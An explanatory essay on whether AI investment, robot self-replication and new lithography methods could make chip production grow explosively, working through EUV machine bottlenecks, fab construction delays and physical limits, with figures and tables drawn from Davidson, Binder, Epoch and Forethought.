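AI investment is nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If AI investment kept growing at that rate while the world economy grew by 3 percent a year, it would reach 10 percent of world output in under five years and exceed all of it in a little over nine, so its growth has to slow before then.

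How fast chips can multiply after that depends on economic growth. Suppose AI investment can't go above 10 percent of world output (an arbitrary limit) and that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, the historical rate according to Epoch AI. Once investment reaches the limit, it can grow only as fast as the economy:

| Growth of the world economy | Years until AI investment reaches 10% of output | Yearly growth in new computing power after that |
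|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.6 | 34% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 43% |
| 30% | 8.6 | 69% |

Even an economy that grew by 30 percent a year couldn't support today's 2.5-fold growth in new computing power for long, unless chips also improved faster. So spending AI revenue on more chips can't by itself produce explosive growth in chips unless economic growth also keeps accelerating. This link between economic growth and chip production is the economic loop in Davidson and colleagues' explosion condition.

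The leading AI companies face the limit sooner, because their own computing power has been growing faster than the world's. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, partly because it took a larger share of the world's chips. If OpenAI and its rivals eventually use nearly all of those chips, fourfold growth will require total investment to triple every year, even if chips improve by 30 percent a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of the world's current annual output.

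However, slower investment would not stop progress. If the amount of computing power sold each year has been growing 2.5-fold, the latest year's chips provide about 60 percent of the total sold so far. If spending then stayed flat while computing power per dollar improved by 30 percent a year, the total would still grow by 78 percent in the first year, 57 percent in the second and 47 percent in the third.

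We can't tell from AI revenue alone whether the economy will grow fast enough to support more of it. A company that pays for Anthropic's models may be spending less on other software or staff. Anthropic then has more money for chips, but the world economy grows only if Anthropic's customers produce more than before, or if the staff and money they free up are used to produce something else.

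## Robots, automated construction and new production methods

Chipmakers can order as many fabs as they can pay for, but people have to build the fabs and the machines inside them. If AI and robots did all this work, the chip industry could expand without waiting for more skilled workers. A new way of printing chips without ASML's machines could also help, though in a more limited way.

### The case for robots that build robots

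Suppose 1,000 robots, with their mines and factories, can build another 1,000 robots and another set of mines and factories in two years. Then 2,000 can build another 2,000 in the next two years. Doubling the input doubles the output, so r is exactly 1 and the stock grows at a steady rate. Any improvement in robot technology raises r above 1, and growth accelerates. Davidson and colleagues think some improvement is likely, because more robots can build more chips, which can run more AI to work on robot designs. Mainly for this reason, they estimate a roughly 80 percent chance that the chip production loop would accelerate by itself, the highest of their three loops.

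A company that builds a second, identical factory also has to hire a second workforce, and nobody can manufacture workers. This limits how fast economies grow today. Erdil and Besiroglu's review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), lists the removal of this limit among the main reasons to expect explosive growth. They think most of the nine objections they examine are unlikely to be decisive, but they conclude that high confidence isn't warranted, partly because of possible physical bottlenecks in production.

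The argument works only if everything the robots need doubles along with them. Ore and energy look manageable for the first few doublings. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that mining makes up only about 1 percent of output. In a longer account of the same work, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, he estimates that mining poorer deposits of copper, nickel and similar metals would lower the growth rate of an automated economy by only about a fortieth. Cheap oil would run out sooner. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

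The 80 percent figure covers only whether growth would speed up at some point once robots can do all the physical work, so it doesn't rule out a slow start.

### What one scarce part does

Machines that take two years to reproduce their own value produce half their value each year. If half of that output is more machines and people consume the rest, then

*growth of the stock = ½ × ½ = 25 percent a year*

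At this rate the stock doubles every 3.1 years. If a tenth of the machines also wear out each year, growth falls to 15 percent and doubling takes 5 years. If better robots halved the time the machines take to reproduce their value, growth would be 50 percent before wear.

Now suppose the robots can make everything in a fab except the mirrors for EUV machines, and the supply of mirrors allows only 65 new EUV machines a year. As in the earlier illustration, 300 machines are in service at the start. Everything else grows by 25 percent a year:

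| Year | Everything else in the fabs | EUV machines, which limit wafer output |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 3.2 |

After ten years, the industry has more than nine times as much of everything else but makes only about three times as many leading-edge wafers. By then, the number of EUV machines is growing about 7 percent a year, and more robots can't speed that up unless they can make the machines' mirrors.

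A slow production step can still be scaled. If polishing a mirror takes a year, doubling the number of workshops doubles the output of mirrors a year later. Binder makes this point in reply to a commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* who expected leading-edge chips to be the main bottleneck. He thinks chips are too small a share of the economy's capital to hold it back, and that larger investment can make up for long lead times. The commenter wasn't convinced that money could overcome the difficulty of expanding such a complex industry so much. Binder conceded that a chip bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of his data.

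He also argues that if AI can do all but one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before it needs more people. This seems right for work that most people can learn quickly, but it is much less convincing for polishing EUV mirrors, which a former warehouse worker may need years to learn. But an AI that had learned the skill could teach it to many people at once, or control a machine that does the polishing.

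### From better-run factories to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note that they describe as rough, divide the growth of automated industry into stages. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching through cameras and giving each person advice. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

*2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) ≈ 10*

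The factors probably overlap, since some firms do better because they have better workers. More productive workers would also soon need more machines and materials. The factor of 3 compares average firms with the best, so little of it applies to TSMC, already one of the best-run manufacturers in the world. The gap between American and Taiwanese building times suggests that fab construction has more room for improvement.

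In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. The world's robot population last doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could at first double in about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it. One calculation uses American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, factories take about two years to produce as much value as their physical capital is worth. They shorten this to a year or less, mainly because AI could run factories better.

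They put less weight on a calculation for a humanoid robot. A robot that works day and night as well as a very good worker might do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price holds only if the factory already exists. Once the world needs new robot factories, their cost and construction time raise the estimate to one or two years, before savings on human labour bring it back to about one. An appendix to the note gives "a few years" instead, so one year is better read as the optimistic end of their range.

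Growth could then accelerate. In many industries, costs have halved after production doubled between one and five times, and if robots cost half as much to make, their number can grow twice as fast. Suppose this takes three doublings, roughly the figure for the whole economy, and each of the first three takes a year. The next three take six months each, then three months, and so on:

*3 + 1½ + ¾ + … = 6 years*

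With one doubling per halving of cost, the sum is 2 years, and with five it is 10. Like Solomonoff's model, this ends in a singularity only because the doubling time can shrink to zero. Davidson and Hadshar instead take days or weeks as the limit, which they associate with a third stage of nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from the smallest parts. Their evidence is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but not that a system that must also make 3-nanometre chips could double as quickly.

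### A second estimate, and what it leaves out

Binder gets a similar answer from different data. The US government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it uses. Aluminium smelting, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and the machinery makers need aluminium. Binder uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that could grow fastest if they reinvested everything. He finds that with robots and computers in place of workers, this economy would double about once a year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of its output.

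Growth would start more slowly because today's economy has too many restaurants and too few machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and then two years to double again. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the early phase as a small robot sector that reinvests all of its output and also receives outside investment. If such a sector can grow by about 80 percent a year on its own and investors add 2 percent of GDP a year, its machines would be worth 64 percent of a year's GDP after five years, although investors would have put in only 10 percent. With twice the outside investment, the sector would reach that size only about a year sooner.

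These figures describe industry in general and use data from 2017, before any fab used EUV in volume production, so they can't capture what it takes to make today's AI chips. Binder's economy could double every year while leading-edge chips lagged behind, since it doesn't need many of them at first. He assumes that eight AI chips can run about 30 robots around the clock, so ten million robots would need fewer than 3 million chips. But he bases this ratio on an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At the upper end, the supply of chips would limit the number of robots too.

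### Why fabs would double more slowly

Fabs take longer to build than most factories, and this delay matters more the faster everything else grows. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* uses a simple equation for it:

*growth rate = yearly output per unit of machinery × e^(−growth rate × delay)*

The last factor is there because the machines that enter service today date from an earlier time, when there were fewer machines to make them. Solving the equation with all output reinvested and no wear gives these doubling times:

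| Time machines need to reproduce their own value | No delay | 1-year delay | 3-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17 months | 2 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 year | 8 months | 15 months | 2 years |
| 10 weeks | 7 weeks | 6 months | 1 year |

Machines that are ten times as productive double ten times as fast if there is no delay, but less than three times as fast if there is a three-year delay. Robots that could build a fab in months would therefore raise chip output more than much cheaper equipment would.

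*The AI industrial explosion part 3* assumes that AI eliminates the time spent on permits and brings construction down to the fastest times on record, such as the 168 days Tesla took to build its Shanghai car factory. It also assumes that AI could cut the time needed to process a leading-edge wafer from 90 days to 30. On these assumptions and with better production methods, Binder's central estimate is that the economy could double every four to eight months. However, a fab, unlike a car factory, needs a year or two of trial production to raise its yield to the point where most of its chips work. Binder counts this time, along with the time concrete takes to harden, among the delays that AI can shorten but not remove.

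### Robots in 2026

The robots needed to start automating construction and chip production don't exist yet. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but the robots can't do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. Manufacturers also make about 570,000 robotic arms a year, with carmakers and electronics companies among the major customers, but that output doubles only every eight years. AI-controlled robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, according to Binder, but replacing a seal in an EUV machine is much harder.

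In fabs, robots already carry the wafers and machines process them, while people do most of the repairs. Construction is much less automated. Builders use robots for narrow tasks such as marking floor plans or driving piles, but people still do most of the pipework and wiring, which vary from room to room.

This is why the Samsung engineer expects even perfect robots to add less than 1 percent to a fab's output. The engineer's point is sound, but most of the labour behind a wafer is elsewhere. Workers in a new fab account for less than 2 percent of a wafer's cost and equipment for about two thirds. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. If that holds for chipmaking equipment, then

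*labour hidden in the equipment = ½ × ⅔ = about a third of the wafer's cost*

The true share is probably lower, because part of the price of a fab's machines is profit for ASML and other toolmakers. It would still be many times the share for workers inside the fab. Robots could therefore raise chip output far more at ASML, at its suppliers and on building sites than inside the fab.

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, also identify labour as the limit. They consider a large expansion of chip production plausible, but find that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that expanding manufacturing alone would provide more than 10^36 operations of cumulative computing by 2034. If labour is the bottleneck, AI that could do skilled work would relieve it directly.

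A shortage of robots probably wouldn't hold up fab construction for long. If 100 fabs were being built at once with 10,000 builders each, about 250,000 robots working day and night could replace the builders. Reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints, are the part most likely to run short, but Denain and Rivière estimate that the world already makes enough of them for 500,000 humanoids a year, if no other product used them. If demand surged at the end of 2027 because robots had become useful, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Their estimate doesn't count robots helping to build more robots, which would matter mostly later.

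Building new robot factories would cause some of the delay, since it takes 6 to 9 months at best in China and usually two years or more in the West. But the chip industry could outbid most other buyers for the first useful robots. The robots' skill at fab construction would matter more than their number.

### Printing chips without EUV

Chipmakers can also get around the shortage of EUV machines by making advanced chips without them. SMIC, China's largest foundry, already does this because export controls keep it from buying EUV machines. It uses older immersion machines to make 7-nanometre chips, including AI processors for Huawei. It prints the finest layers in several passes, and each pass adds cost and another chance of a defect.

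This wouldn't help the rest of the world much. At 7 nanometres, one EUV pass can replace three or four immersion passes. If the two kinds of machine processed wafers equally fast, matching the 65 EUV machines that ASML expects to make in 2026 would take 195 to 260 extra immersion machines. ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year, and fabs already use them for other layers. Finer processes would need even more passes. It might be more practical to make some AI chips on older processes that don't need EUV, though these chips would use more silicon and electricity for the same work.

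Other companies want to replace EUV light. Substrate, an American start-up, plans to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator, which have a shorter wavelength. In October 2025 it showed printed patterns that it said were as fine as those from ASML's newest machines. This is an early step, because a production machine also has to align dozens of layers to within nanometres and run reliably for months. ASML is still making its high-NA EUV machines more reliable after more than ten years of work.

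Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned stamp into the resist instead of using optics. Canon has offered a nanoimprint machine since 2023 and says it can print lines fine enough for a 5-nanometre process. A research institute in Texas received one in 2024. Because the stamp touches the wafer, a speck of dirt can damage the stamp and spoil every chip it prints afterwards. The technique would be easier to introduce in memory chips than in AI processors, because memory chips have spare cells that can replace faulty ones.

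Multi-beam machines draw the pattern with many electron beams and need no mask. Chip companies use them to make masks, but printing wafers requires far more speed. If a machine draws in spots 10 nanometres wide, a 300-millimetre wafer has about 700 trillion spots per layer. To keep up with an EUV machine that prints 230 wafers an hour, a multi-beam machine would have to draw about 45 trillion spots a second. These machines are better suited to small batches and test chips, where skipping the masks saves time and money.

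AI could speed up work on any of these methods, for instance by simulating how resist reacts to X-rays. But chipmakers don't seem to be counting on a replacement for ASML's machines soon, since they are paying the company large deposits for machines due in 2028. If one of the methods succeeded, output would rise only until something else ran short, quite possibly high-bandwidth memory.

More accurate simulation would save time with any kind of lithography. If it made yield learning unnecessary, a new American fab could reach full production in 42 months instead of 60. No simulation comes close to that today, so engineers still have to make test wafers.

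### Very large fabs

A large integrated fab would put logic, memory and packaging on one site. This would save shipping and some waiting, but processing the wafers would take just as long. Musk's Terafab is the best-known plan for a very large fab. TSMC would use Terafab's capacity only if TSMC ran the fab, which suggests that even a very rich newcomer may depend on an established foundry's know-how.

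A newcomer would also need the same machines as everyone else. Suppose each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and each machine makes 230 an hour, 80 percent of the time. The last column uses Creative Strategies' estimate of what TSMC's newest capacity costs:

| Wafers per month | EUV machines needed | Cost of the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 15 | $56–60 billion |
| 1 million | About 150 | $560–600 billion |

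The smaller fab would cost nearly as much as TSMC plans to invest worldwide in 2026. The larger one would need more EUV machines than ASML is likely to make in all of 2028. If Terafab bought machines that TSMC or Samsung would otherwise have bought, world chip output would hardly change. Terafab would add capacity if it found a way to build and equip fabs faster, or if its orders led ASML to expand further.

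### How far away the physical limits are

Davidson and colleagues also estimated how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. Chip technology could improve by a factor of about a million, and chip production could grow by a factor of about 100,000 using energy captured on Earth.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) explains the figure for chip technology, which concerns computing per unit of energy. Today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule. A principle of physics called Landauer's limit sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, which allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If each operation erases about ten bits, then

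*room for improvement = (3 × 10^20 / 10) / 10^13 = 3 million-fold*

That is about six and a half orders of magnitude. Current chip technology can improve only about 200-fold, and the rest would require a different kind of chip that nobody has designed. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle exceed the limit, so the figure could be too low as well as too high.

For production, Forethought starts from an estimate that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. That share could rise about 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these increases would allow 300,000 times as much energy for AI chips. Capturing all the Sun's output from space would multiply that by another billion.

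The estimate for solar power on Earth is a theoretical upper limit. A 3,000-fold increase in today's electricity use would take energy equal to about 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would have to catch a quarter of all that sunlight, so they would cover an area nearly as large as all the land on Earth. If people allowed panels on only a hundredth of that area, chip production could still grow by three and a half orders of magnitude, to about 3,000 times today's level, instead of five and a half.

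A distant limit says nothing about how fast the industry will approach it. Growing 300,000-fold takes about 18 doublings:

| Chip production doubles every | Years to grow 300,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 5.3 years (SEMI's projection for wafer capacity) | 96 |
| 2.6 years (30 percent growth a year) | 47 |
| 1 year (Binder's estimate for an automated economy) | 18 |

Chip technology has less time before it needs a new approach. If energy efficiency doubled every two years, current technology would use up its remaining 200-fold improvement in about 15 years, or sooner if progress were faster. A distant limit gives a feedback loop more time to accelerate, but a loop with r below 1 would slow down long before reaching it.
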